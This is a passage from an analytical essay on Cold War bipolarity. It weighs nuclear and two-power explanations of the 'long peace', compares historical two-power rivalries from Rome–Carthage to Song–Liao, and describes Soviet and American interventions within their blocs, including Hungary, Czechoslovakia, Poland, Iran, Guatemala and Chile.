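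Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* notes that Mueller's claim is impossible to prove or disprove. His argument works best for the late 1940s, when both countries remembered World War II vividly and the Soviet Union had no usable bomb. Jervis's argument is stronger for the later crises, when leaders worried that events might move faster than they could respond.

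### The crises

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin. McCauley's *Cold War 1949–1953* calls this the first time that war between the United States and the Soviet Union became possible. Stalin expected the Western powers to leave, because his advisers had not imagined that aircraft could supply the city. American and British planes delivered 2.3 million tons of cargo over fifteen months, according to the Air Force History Support Office's *To Save a City*. President Truman rejected a proposal to force the road open with an armed convoy, and Soviet forces harassed the planes but did not shoot them down. Each side acted so that fighting would start only if the other fired first. The American atomic monopoly had not prevented the blockade, but it may have made Stalin more careful about how he enforced it.

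The Korean War began after Stalin misjudged the United States. Soviet documents available since the 1990s show that he refused North Korea's requests to invade the South until early 1950, when he decided that the Americans would probably stay out. The Americans then misjudged China, which entered the war after they advanced into North Korea. Waltz associated such mistakes with multipolar worlds, yet these two happened within months of each other in a bipolar one. The superpowers did manage to limit the war. Truman refused to extend it to China, and Stalin kept his pilots away from enemy-held territory. Mueller thinks the Soviet Union learned from Korea not to try such open invasions again.

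Waltz's example of a superpower restraining its allies is the Suez crisis of 1956. The Soviet Union also became involved in that crisis. It hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, though it had little ability to carry them out, and proposed a joint Soviet-American force to intervene in Egypt. President Eisenhower rejected the proposal and warned the Soviet Union to stay out, while continuing to press Britain and France to leave.

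Berlin nearly brought the superpowers into combat again in 1961. East Germany built the wall in August, and in October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a crossing point for about sixteen hours before President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, arranged through a private channel for both sides to back away. Declassified papers show that Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen had studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet force of long-range weapons. The United States had more than 22,000 nuclear weapons by then, and the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach American territory. Kennedy still did not attack, and a small chance of losing a few cities seems to have been enough to deter him, so deterrence did not require equal arsenals.

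The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 was more dangerous than either government realised. The Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba that could hit American cities, and Kennedy's military advisers wanted to bomb and invade. They did not know that about 42,000 Soviet troops were on the island, several times the American estimate, with nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission. The same day, another U-2 strayed over Soviet territory by mistake. Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word", which Jervis quotes to show how much the president feared accidents. American sailors were also dropping practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later said that the captain had ordered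 the crew to prepare the torpedo before others calmed him down, though accounts differ.

Khrushchev withdrew the missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, had urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev rejected this and settled the crisis without consulting him. That fits Waltz's view that a superpower need not follow a reckless ally, but his theory gives little reason to think that bipolarity would prevent a war started by a stray plane or a frightened submarine captain.

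In October 1973 Israel surrounded an Egyptian army near the end of a war in which the superpowers had armed opposite sides. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote that he might send troops alone if the United States would not join him. American officials put their forces, including nuclear forces, on worldwide alert while President Nixon was apparently asleep. According to a Soviet diplomat who took part in the discussions, the alert puzzled the leaders in Moscow, who decided not to respond with one of their own. The United States then pressed Israel to let supplies through to the trapped army. This time the superpowers restrained their clients, but only after those clients had drawn them into a confrontation.

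The war scare of 1983 is evidence against the idea that long rivalry makes two powers better at reading each other. In September a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American general noticed but chose not to raise the alert level of his own forces. A secret review for the president in 1990, declassified in 2015, concluded that the United States may have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack, but the United States did not understand at the time how its exercise looked to the Soviet Union.

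These cases make luck hard to dismiss. If the chance of war had been 1.5 percent a year, the chance of 45 years of peace would have been about one in two. At 5 percent a year, it would have been one in ten. The peaceful outcome rules out a very high yearly risk, but it is consistent with one that most people would find unacceptable over a lifetime.

### How each kept the other from dominating

Neither superpower could run the world, because the other could usually protect a state that wanted to resist. American help kept West Berlin and South Korea from coming under communist rule. After Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Stalin in 1948, the United States sent him money and weapons. Soviet support helped Cuba's communist government survive close to the American coast. The United States bombed North Vietnam but did not invade it, largely because it feared that China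 or the Soviet Union would enter the war.

The protector can easily get too much credit. Truman believed that his nuclear threat had driven Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946. But Mueller cites McGeorge Bundy, a former White House adviser, who reassessed the episode and found that Truman had not communicated the threat very well and that the Iranian government's own manoeuvres mattered more.

The two governments also accepted limits. In 1955 they both withdrew their troops from Austria, which became neutral. The Soviet Union never seized West Berlin, and the United States sent no troops to defend Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968. These limits helped keep the superpowers from fighting, but they left states deep inside one superpower's sphere of influence without a protector. The rivalry did most to protect the independence of states such as Yugoslavia, which the opposing superpower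 could reach and had some reason to help.

### The wars in other countries

A superpower's protection could also turn a country into a battlefield. The death tolls below are rough, because few of these countries kept reliable records during the fighting and some estimates include deaths from hunger and disease.

| War | Main outside powers | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States, China, Soviet Union | 2 to 3 million |
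| Vietnam, 1955–75 | United States, Soviet Union, China | 1.5 to 3.5 million |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | Soviet Union, Cuba, South Africa, United States | 500,000 or more, many after the Cold War |
| Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Soviet Union, United States, Pakistan | About 1 million |

The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin estimates in *The Cold War's Killing Fields* (2018) that more than 20 million people died in all the wars of the period. The superpowers did not cause all of those wars. Many began as struggles over independence or over who would rule afterwards, and the fighting in Angola and Afghanistan continued for years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But foreign weapons and money made several of them longer and deadlier.

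Nuclear weapons may have contributed to this violence while preventing something worse. In 1965 the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that if both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel freer to fight smaller ones. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. In a passage that International Policy Digest quotes, Gaddis conceded that this "peace" was "not, I daresay, what most of us have in mind".

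### What one case can settle

The long peace is difficult to explain mainly because the outcome barely varied. The table uses Waltz's view that there were already two superpowers in 1945.

| Period | Two superpowers? | Could each devastate the other? | War between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | Yes | No | None |
| 1950 to early 1960s | Yes | Increasingly | Only secret air combat over Korea |
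| Mid-1960s to 1989 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Since 1991 | No | Yes | None |

Peace held for a few years before there were two nuclear arsenals, and it has held for much longer since there were two superpowers. So neither was always necessary for peace, but the table can't show how much either one lowered the risk of war while it lasted.

Two other pairs of nuclear-armed states have fought each other but stopped well short of full-scale war. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999. Neither pair consisted of two superpowers, so these cases give the nuclear explanation some support from outside the US–Soviet rivalry, which the explanation based on bipolarity lacks. The support is modest because there are few such pairs and each had other reasons to stop.

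The Cold War shows that two hostile great powers can avoid a major war for four decades, even when they misread each other badly. But we cannot conclude from it that three or four great powers with the same weapons and the same memories of 1945 would have done worse.

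## How earlier two-power rivalries ended

The Cold War ended when one superpower gave up the contest and then broke apart. Other two-power rivalries ended when the two sides agreed to stop fighting, when one destroyed the other, or when a third power overtook them. Many of these two-power systems were short-lived, and a single power often dominated afterwards, though never permanently.

In this section, "stability" means durability: the number of great powers stays the same.

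### How long two-power systems last

One of the longest records comes from East Asia. Wilkinson (1999), in *Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850*, judged how many great powers the region had at 25-year intervals, giving 116 readings. The table is calculated from his list, counting each reading as 25 years. The last column counts any system with a single leading state, whether or not that state controlled its neighbours.

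| Great powers | Readings | Separate periods | Average length | Periods followed by one leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 14 | 12 | 29 years | 6 |
| Three | 11 | 6 | 46 years | 4 |
| Four or more | 32 | 11 | 73 years | 3 |

The averages are rough. Ten of the twelve two-power periods appear in only one reading, so each could have lasted anywhere from a few months to almost fifty years. The broad definition of multipolarity also raises the average in the last row.

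Estimates of how long two-power systems last depend heavily on which cases a researcher includes. Motin's six systems averaged about 170 years. The Cold War, at roughly 45 years, was long compared with Wilkinson's East Asian cases but short compared with Motin's.

Other regions give mixed results. *The Globalization of the World Systems* (Wilkinson, 2004) used graphs of four ancient systems to examine Waltz's claim that two-power systems are more stable. The claim did not fit East Asia, was compatible with India and southwest Asia, and could not be adequately tested in northeast Africa. *The Polarity Structure of the Central World System/Civilization, 1500-700 BC* (Wilkinson, 2002) found mostly systems with one great power or several in the Near East during that period.

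*Analysis of Power-Structure Fluctuations*, which covers South Asia from 500 BC to AD 1800, found that India had an unusual tendency to return to having one or two great powers. The next change in the number of powers depended on how many there were at the time, and apparently not on how long that number had lasted. If that holds elsewhere, a two-power system that has survived for a century is no less likely to end than a new one.

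### Rivals that stopped fighting

China's Song dynasty and the Liao empire to its north kept a negotiated peace for more than a century. The Liao's rulers were Khitans, a nomadic people from Manchuria, and they held what is now Beijing. Song armies attacked them in 979 and 986 and failed both times. In 1004 the Liao invaded and came close to the Song capital, Kaifeng, but did not take it. The two emperors made peace in January 1005 and agreed to treat each other as brothers. The Song promised the Liao 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 ounces of silver a year, which was much cheaper than fighting.

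Whether the Song and Liao formed a two-power system is debatable. Wilkinson codes the region as bipolar in 975, but by 1000 he adds a third power, the Tangut state of Western Xia, which had expanded at the Song's expense. In 1025 he no longer counts the Song as a great power. The Song state was ten or twenty times the size of the Liao, but he thinks its payments made it a vassal of two states with stronger armies. Historians who stress the treaty's brotherly language see an agreement between equals.

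A third power ended the peace between the Song and the Liao. The Jurchens, who had been subjects of the Liao, declared war on the Liao in 1114, and the Song joined in to recover land in the north. The Liao fell in 1125. Two years later the Jurchens took Kaifeng and captured the Song emperor. The Song held on in the south and again sided with a third power against a rival, helping the Mongols destroy the Jurchen state in 1234. The Mongols finished conquering the Song in 1279.

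France's Valois kings and the Habsburgs stopped fighting because they ran out of money. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* dates their rivalry from 1519, when Charles of Spain, a Habsburg, became Holy Roman emperor and his lands threatened to surround France. The French king, Francis I, had his allies invade Habsburg territory. Charles's army captured Francis at Pavia in 1525 and sacked Rome in 1527, but neither side could win decisively. They made peace in 1559, and France gave up its claims in Italy.

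France then went through decades of civil war, and Spain dominated Western Europe until France recovered in the seventeenth century. Charles had already limited Habsburg domination by dividing his lands between his son and his brother.

Hopf, who studied this period, thought Europe had become bipolar by its end. But Francis also had an ally in the Ottoman Empire, which seized a third of Hungary in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529, so it is hard to exclude the Ottomans from Europe's great powers.

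### Rivals that destroyed the other side

Rome and Carthage fought three wars. Rome won Sicily in the first (264–241 BC). In the second, the Carthaginian general Hannibal invaded Italy and destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, but most of Rome's Italian allies stayed loyal and Rome raised new armies. After losing at Zama in 202 BC, Carthage had to give up all but ten of its warships, pay Rome for fifty years, and ask Roman permission before going to war.

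Defeat in the Second Punic War ended Carthage as a great power, but the city lasted another half-century. In 149 BC Rome demanded that the Carthaginians hand over their weapons, and they did. When Rome then ordered them to abandon their city and move inland, they refused. Roman troops took Carthage in 146 BC, destroyed it and sold the survivors into slavery.

Before 202 BC, Rome and Carthage were the two great powers of the western Mediterranean. The great powers in the east were Egypt, Macedon and the Seleucid Empire, which Motin treats as a separate system. After defeating Carthage, Rome defeated Macedon in 197 BC and the Seleucids about seven years later. So the end of the rivalry between Rome and Carthage soon endangered states that had taken little part in it.

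The weaker state can also outlast the stronger one. Wilkinson counts two great powers in East Asia in 1625, Ming China and the Manchus. The Manchus were descendants of the Jurchens and had a tiny fraction of China's population. Famine in 1627 and 1628 drove many Chinese into banditry, and by 1636 the bandits had formed two large rebel armies. Floods, epidemics and bankruptcy weakened the government further. Rebels took Beijing in 1644, and a Ming general let the Manchus through the Great Wall to fight them. The Manchus kept the city, recruited Ming troops who had changed sides, and ruled China until 1912.

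### Rivals that a third power overtook

Athens and Sparta had divided most of Greece into two alliances by the time they went to war in 431 BC. The war was near stalemate until Athens sent a large expedition to Sicily in 415 BC and lost almost all of it two years later. Persia wanted the Greek cities of Asia Minor back, so it paid for Spartan fleets. One of these destroyed the Athenian navy in 405 BC, and Athens surrendered the next year. Persia was richer than either side and could decide which one won, so Greece was a two-power system only if one leaves Persia out.

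When Athens surrendered in 404 BC, ending the Peloponnesian War, Sparta's allies Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy the city, but Sparta refused. Within ten years both had joined Athens in a war against Sparta. Thebes broke Spartan power at Leuctra in 371 BC, ending 33 years of Spartan dominance. Macedon, a minor kingdom during the Peloponnesian War, defeated Athens and Thebes in 338 BC and took control of Greece.

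The Byzantine and Persian empires exhausted each other through war. Rome, and later Byzantium, had fought the Persians on and off for centuries without either side conquering the other. In 602 mutineers killed the Byzantine emperor Maurice, and the Persian king, Khosrow II, used the murder as a reason to attack. His armies took Jerusalem in 614 and then Egypt, and in 626 they threatened Constantinople together with the Avars, a people from the Balkans. The Byzantine emperor Heraclius allied with the Turks, invaded Persia and won. The peace of 628 returned the border roughly to where it had been before the war.

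Arab armies attacked both Byzantium and Persia within a decade of the end of their last war. Persia had gone through a string of rulers in four years of civil war, and the Arabs had conquered all of it by 651. Byzantium lost Syria and Egypt but survived for another eight centuries. Neither empire had treated the Arabs as a serious rival while it was focused on the other.

### Why the Soviet Union gave up

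The US–Soviet rivalry ended before the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. By the end of 1990, communist governments had fallen across most of Eastern Europe, Germany had united inside NATO, and the two superpowers no longer treated each other as enemies. Rasler and Thompson (2013), in *How Rivalries End*, recall that this surprised many, if not all, observers, who had assumed that the East–West division was permanent.

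Economic decline gave Soviet leaders a strong reason to reform. American intelligence estimated that growth had fallen from more than 5 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent in the early 1980s, and that the armed forces took roughly 15 percent of the country's output. Then the price of oil, the main Soviet export, fell by about half in 1986. But poor countries can keep up a military rivalry for a long time, as North Korea has. Decline doesn't explain why Soviet leaders gave up so much, or why they did it so peacefully.

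Mikhail Gorbachev's choices help explain how the Cold War ended. After he took power in 1985, he loosened censorship and allowed contested elections, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. His predecessors had sent tanks into Hungary and Czechoslovakia, but he sent none when East Europeans turned against their governments in 1989. He did not mean to break up the Soviet Union, but the freedoms he allowed let nationalists organise in its republics. A failed coup by hardliners in August 1991 destroyed what authority the central government had left, and in December more than 90 percent of voters in Ukraine chose independence.

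Outside pressure probably mattered less. The American military build-up of the early 1980s and the war in Afghanistan made the rivalry more expensive. However, Soviet policy was most hostile in 1983, when the pressure was greatest, and Soviet military spending did not rise sharply in response to the American increase. Gorbachev had worried about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, but in February 1987 he stopped insisting on limits to the shield as a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

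Nuclear weapons also made withdrawing from Eastern Europe less frightening for the Soviet Union. Earlier Soviet leaders had wanted the region as a barrier against another invasion. By the 1980s nobody could invade the Soviet Union without risking destruction, so it could lose the barrier and still be safe from attack.

Wilkinson's list includes an older case of internal collapse, in Burma. He counts Burma as a second great power beside Ming China in 1575, after King Bayinnaung had conquered most of his neighbours. This is generous, because China was so much larger. Constant conscription impoverished the Burmese, rebellions broke out every year from 1581, and five invasions of Siam failed. By 1599 Burma had split into warring states. China had little to do with the collapse, just as the Soviet republics did not secede on American orders.

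### What larger collections of rivalries show

Rivalries between great powers are rare, so researchers have also studied how rivalries between states of all sizes end. Echevarria (2026), in *Strategic Rivalries*, reports the results for 139 rivalries since 1815, using figures from Rasler and Thompson's book. In 62 of them, one side lost the ability to compete. Most of those losers suffered a decisive military defeat or a political or economic collapse, while about 15 accepted the other side's superiority to avoid a war. Another 76 rivalries ended peacefully, with both sides still able to compete. (The categories do not quite add up to 139.)

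Peaceful endings were slightly more common than defeats and collapses. But many of these rivals were small or middle-sized neighbours, and a border dispute between such states may be easier to settle than a contest for world leadership.

Whether the Cold War ended peacefully while both sides could still compete, or with one side's collapse, depends on whether researchers date its end to 1989–1990 or to December 1991. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, argued that waiting for a long gap in military disputes misses the true date of most endings, and that researchers should also look for the settlement of the disputed issues. This criterion favours the earlier date. *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration*, a related study of 63 long rivalries, tested domestic politics and the importance of the issues, alongside security concerns, as influences on how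 long rivalries last, which is a sensible approach to a case like Gorbachev's.

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made a much better-known list of sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Portugal and Spain were among the four exceptions. They came close to war over Columbus's discoveries, but the pope proposed a line dividing the new lands between them, and in 1494 they agreed to move it further west. Neither could easily afford a war, and both kings feared excommunication. The agreement kept the peace, but Portugal lost its independence in 1580, when the Spanish king took the Portuguese throne.

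Allison's count of twelve wars in sixteen cases is not a good estimate of the risk of war, because it depends on which cases are listed. RSIS (2019) noted that he included Sweden's challenge to the Habsburgs but left out Prussia's challenge to Austria. That omission doesn't help his critics much, since Prussia and Austria fought in 1866 and adding them would raise the share of wars. Missing peaceful cases matter more, but they are harder to find because peaceful transitions leave less of a record. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* reports that only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 met the project's criteria. *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* also criticizes how such lists measure power and how vaguely they explain why a transition should cause a war.

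Alliances might explain the outcomes on the list just as well. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap* finds that nine of the ten cases with rival alliances led to war, compared with three of the six without. This is weak evidence, because if alliances made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.

Many of Allison's cases also took place in multipolar systems. His list includes Habsburg rivalries with France, the Ottoman Empire and Sweden, and the first two overlapped. The list therefore provides some evidence about rising powers, but little about systems with only two great powers.

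### Did declining powers start the wars?

Copeland expects the declining side of a two-power rivalry to start the war, often while the two are still about equal. Only some of the cases above support this.

| Conflict | Who attacked | Attacker's position | Fits Copeland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peloponnesian War, 431 BC | Sparta | Feared the growth of Athens | Yes |
| Second Punic War, 218 BC | Carthage | Had already lost Sicily and Sardinia | Probably |
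| Third Punic War, 149 BC | Rome | Far stronger | No |
| Byzantine–Persian war, 602 | Persia | Saw an opening after a mutiny | Unclear |
| Habsburg–Valois wars, 1521 | France | Feared Charles's gains | Yes |
| Manchu war on the Ming, 1618 | Manchus | Rising | No |
| US–Soviet rivalry, 1980s | Neither | Soviet Union in decline | No |

Copeland's theory is best at explaining how evenly matched rivals went to war. It is worse at explaining how rivalries ended, because Rome and the Manchus attacked when they were strong or rising and their opponents were weak. Khosrow of Persia was not in long-term decline, but he could expect Byzantium to recover from the mutiny, and a supporter of Copeland could call that a fear of future weakness. On that reading, almost any attack on a state in temporary trouble would fit the theory.

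Echevarria advises the United States to practice "strategic preclusion", which means closing off a rival's options before it can use them, for example in a technology race. He accepts that a rival that loses too much too quickly might go to war. If Copeland is right, successful preclusion would create the most dangerous conditions, because it would convince the rival that its decline was steep and permanent.

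### Whether two powers prevent domination by one

While both powers last, each can stop the other from dominating everyone, but two-power systems have not reliably prevented domination later. In Wilkinson's list for East Asia, one state led a century after 7 of the 14 two-power readings (50 percent). One state led at 49 percent of all readings, so having two powers gave no extra protection against domination a century later. Systems with four or more great powers were followed by a single leading state less often, after 9 of 32 readings (28 percent).

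East Asia may be a poor guide to other regions, because a state that united China had far more people than any neighbour. But a similar pattern is likely elsewhere, because when one of two great powers collapses, no third is left to hold back the survivor.

Six two-power periods gave way to a single leading state, and two of those states had lost that position by the next reading. The longest-lasting leader was the Manchu state, which was still dominant when the list ends in 1850. Leading states can also fall apart without a successor. In *After Polarity*, a 2014 doctoral dissertation at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, Kopalyan argues that scholars have neglected "nonpolar" systems, which have no great powers, and asks whether they tend to follow periods of dominance by one. Both nonpolar readings in Wilkinson's East Asian list followed such periods.

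Many of the challengers that overturned these rivalries or their winners came from the edges of the state system or from outside it, including the Macedonians, the Arabs, the Jurchens and, in nineteenth-century China, the Europeans. The system now covers the whole world, so any new challenger to a future winner would have to come from among states the winner already knew about and could try to hold back.

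## How the superpowers enforced conformity in their blocs

The United States and the Soviet Union kept each other from dominating the world, but each came close to dominating its own bloc. Both replaced governments there, including allied ones, when they feared losing control of a country. The Soviet Union relied mainly on party discipline and, when that failed, on military force. The United States more often used secret funding and sympathetic army officers.

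In this section, "stability" means the survival of states as independent countries. Almost every country discussed below continued to exist throughout, so the issue is how much independence it kept.

### Why small countries mattered

When there are only two great powers, a country that leaves one bloc may join the other. Suppose each bloc has 50 units of power and a country with 2 units leaves. If it becomes neutral, its old bloc falls 2 units behind, but if it changes sides, the gap is 4. Soviet leaders reasoned this way during the Hungarian uprising of 1956, which coincided with the British and French attack on Egypt. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956), Khrushchev told the party's ruling committee that withdrawing from Hungary would give "a great boost" to the Americans, British and French, who would then add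 Hungary to Egypt.

This arithmetic can't fully explain the interventions, because Hungary and Guatemala added very little to either side's strength. By Waltz's reasoning, superpowers that could absorb a change of sides by China could easily have absorbed one by Hungary or Guatemala. Leaders seem to have been more afraid that one defection would lead to others. Malin, the party official who took the notes on Hungary, recorded that supporters of force wanted to stop the uprising from spreading through Eastern Europe. *Covert Regime Change* (O'Rourke 2018) quotes a document in which American planners worried about "Communist contagion" from Guatemala.

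The Soviet fear that one defection would lead to others was realistic. Once Gorbachev let Poland and Hungary move away from communist rule in 1989, communist governments fell in four more countries within months. The same American fear is harder to judge. Few Latin American countries followed Cuba after its 1959 revolution, but the United States worked hard to prevent it.

### Why the rival usually stayed out

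Each superpower mostly left the other's sphere of influence alone because rescuing a state there would have risked a world war for a small gain. Such a state was usually close to the dominant superpower's army and far from its rival's. Each superpower also wanted to act freely in its own region. During the Hungarian uprising, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said publicly that the United States did not see the East European countries as potential military allies. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Soviet Union protested at the United Nations and did little else.

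The restraint resulted partly from failure. From 1949 to 1956 the United States secretly supported dissidents and exiles across Eastern Europe and in several Soviet republics, and O'Rourke finds that all these efforts failed. By 1952, State Department planners thought that resistance there could probably survive only in people's minds. Cuba, which changed sides and survived with Soviet support, was the main exception.

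### How the Soviet Union kept control

Communist parties in Eastern Europe controlled the police, the army, the press and most important jobs, and Soviet leaders strongly influenced who ran the parties. This control, backed by Soviet troops in several of the countries, was enough to maintain conformity in most years.

Soviet control of Eastern Europe nearly failed twice in October 1956. The Polish party chose a leader, Władysław Gomułka, without Soviet approval. On 21 October, according to Vladimir Malin's notes of their meeting, the Soviet leaders agreed to "refrain from military intervention" and be patient. Gomułka kept Poland communist and in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance. On 23 October an uprising began in Budapest. On 28 October the Soviet leaders still wanted to support Hungary's reformist government under Imre Nagy, and on 30 October they decided against crushing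 the revolt by force. They changed their minds the next day. Nagy had begun talking about leaving the Warsaw Pact, and Khrushchev was confident that there would be "no large-scale war".

Soviet forces attacked on 4 November and put János Kádár in charge. About 2,500 Hungarians died and some 200,000 fled abroad. Nagy took shelter in the Yugoslav embassy and left after Soviet and Hungarian officials promised not to harm him. Soviet security troops arrested him at once, according to a note published by World History Commons, and Kádár's government hanged him in 1958.

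In 1968 Czechoslovakia's party leader, Alexander Dubček, promised to keep the country in the Warsaw Pact, but he ended censorship and let people criticise communist rule. In July the Soviet Union and four allies warned his party that its course endangered socialism in all their countries. In August hundreds of thousands of Soviet and allied troops invaded. The Czechoslovak army did not resist, and more than 100 civilians died. By the following April the party had replaced Dubček with a leader who reversed his reforms.

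The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, justified the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia by saying that a threat to socialism in one country concerned every socialist country. Under this policy, which became known as the Brezhnev Doctrine, Soviet leaders in effect claimed the right to decide when an ally had reformed too far.

Poland tested the doctrine in 1980 and 1981, when about 10 million people joined Solidarity, an independent trade union. Soviet leaders pressed the Polish party to suppress it. *Session of the CPSU CC Politburo* (1981) records Brezhnev complaining in April 1981 that the Poles agreed with Soviet recommendations "but in practice do nothing".

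By December the Soviet leaders had ruled out an invasion. The KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, told them on 10 December that they could not risk sending troops even if Solidarity took control of Poland, according to meeting notes published by the Wilson Center Digital Archive. He was worried about Western sanctions. Supporting Poland was already expensive, and its requests would have brought Soviet aid for 1982 to about 4.4 billion rubles. When Polish officials asked for military help and learned that none was coming, one response was "This is terrible news for us!!", according to notes published by the National Security Archive.

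The Polish leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law on 13 December, and his forces detained thousands of people. He later defended this as the only way to avoid a Soviet invasion. The notes are strong evidence against that claim, though Soviet officials had spent more than a year letting the Poles think an invasion was possible. The Soviet Union got the result it wanted without having to enforce the Brezhnev Doctrine.

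### How the United States intervened

In 1948, the United States tried to keep the communists and their socialist allies from winning Italy's first parliamentary election under the new constitution. It threatened to cut off aid if they won, backed Italy's claim to the disputed city of Trieste, and secretly funded the Christian Democrats. The Soviet Union helped the other side. The Christian Democrats won by 48.5 percent to 31 percent, and the communist leader, Palmiro Togliatti, blamed "brutal foreign intervention". Levin's *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* estimates that open interventions typically add about 5 percentage points to the favoured side's vote share. An effect of that size would not have changed who came first, but it could have decided whether the Christian Democrats won a majority of seats.

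Iran belonged to neither bloc in 1953, when the United States and Britain organised a coup against its prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. He had nationalised a British-owned oil company, and American officials feared that the resulting crisis would help the communists. The CIA and British intelligence worked with royalist officers and paid for propaganda and street protests. The first attempt failed, but a second succeeded a few days later. The shah then ruled as an American ally until 1979. The CIA acknowledged in an internal history, released in 2013, that it had directed the coup.

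Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, had taken land from large estates for land reform, including 70 percent of the 566,000 acres that the American-owned United Fruit Company held there. The company lobbied for help, but the documents O'Rourke collected suggest that American officials cared more about keeping the region in line. Dulles privately admitted that it was "impossible to produce evidence clearly tying the Guatemalan government to Moscow". In June 1954 a disaffected colonel invaded with about 480 men, while fake radio broadcasts described a much larger force. The Guatemalan army feared that American troops would follow and refused to fight, and Árbenz resigned ten days later.

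The United States openly intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, after a civil war began there. President Johnson feared that the side trying to restore an elected president, Juan Bosch, would create a "second Cuba". He sent more than 20,000 troops and told the public that American lives were in danger. He also declared that the American nations would not permit another communist government in the hemisphere, a claim much like the one Brezhnev made three years later. The troops stopped Bosch's supporters from winning, and secret American aid then helped a conservative win the 1966 election.

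In Chile the United States tried to keep the socialist Salvador Allende out of power. In 1964 it paid for much of his opponent's campaign and, as Levin found, smuggled in frozen meat to ease a shortage before the vote. Allende won in 1970. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned President Nixon that doing nothing could look like weakness in "a region long considered our sphere of influence". The CIA encouraged a coup before Allende took office, and plotters killed the army commander, who opposed it, but the coup failed. The United States then restricted credit to Chile and funded Allende's opponents until the armed forces overthrew him in September 1973. Senate investigators found no evidence that the United States had taken a direct part in the 1973 coup.

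### How often they interfered

O'Rourke counts 64 covert and 6 overt American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. She defines regime change as replacing a state's effective leadership by significantly altering its ruling elite, administration or institutions. An attempt is covert if the intervening state does not publicly acknowledge its role. She counts a campaign with several plots against one government as one attempt. The American-backed side took power in 39 percent of the covert cases and about two-thirds of the overt ones.

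Success depended heavily on the target. The numbers below come from combining her percentages with her list of cases, and include two operations the United States abandoned before they began.

| Target's alignment | Covert attempts | American-backed side took power |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet ally | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Nonaligned | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| American ally | 23 | 16 (70%) |

About a third of the covert attempts were inside America's own bloc. The high success rate there is partly misleading because it includes elections in Italy, France and Japan, where the United States helped governing parties that might have won anyway.

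About half of the governments that came to power this way were later overthrown violently, such as by a coup or revolution. O'Rourke also compared target countries with similar ones that the United States had left alone. Targets were more likely to have a civil war afterwards, and those where the attempt failed had more military disputes with the United States. The comparison cannot remove every difference between the two groups, because the United States picked countries that were already causing it trouble.

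O'Rourke argues that security, not ideology, drove these operations. In *Roundtable 13-3* (2021), Rovner, Grauer and colleagues praised her evidence, but Grauer asked why a state worried about security would care who governs another country. If a state's position determines its behaviour, as Waltz thought, a new leader should behave much like the old one. O'Rourke's results partly support this, because many new leaders faced the same pressures at home as the old ones and soon disappointed the United States. American officials seem to have overestimated how much they could change by replacing a leader.

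*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) counts 117 cases between 1946 and 2000, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. It defines an intervention as a deliberate act by a foreign state to help or hurt one side in an election, at significant actual or potential cost to itself or the target. The interventions affected about one in nine competitive national elections, and nearly two-thirds were secret. The favoured side gained about 3 percentage points of the vote on average.

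Officials often said afterwards that they had interfered in elections because the other side was doing it too, but Levin found the two superpowers backing opposite sides in only seven elections. The rivalry could still explain the other cases, because a government might fear how a party would align even if that party got no foreign help.

### Comparing the two blocs

The Soviet Union's allies in Eastern Europe held almost no competitive elections to interfere in, so its lower total in Levin's count does not show that it respected elections more. The Soviet Union's most frequent targets were West Germany, Finland and Italy. O'Rourke's count covers only the United States, whose records are unusually open, and leaves out secret aid to keep a friendly government in power, which was a large part of what the Soviet Union did for its allies.

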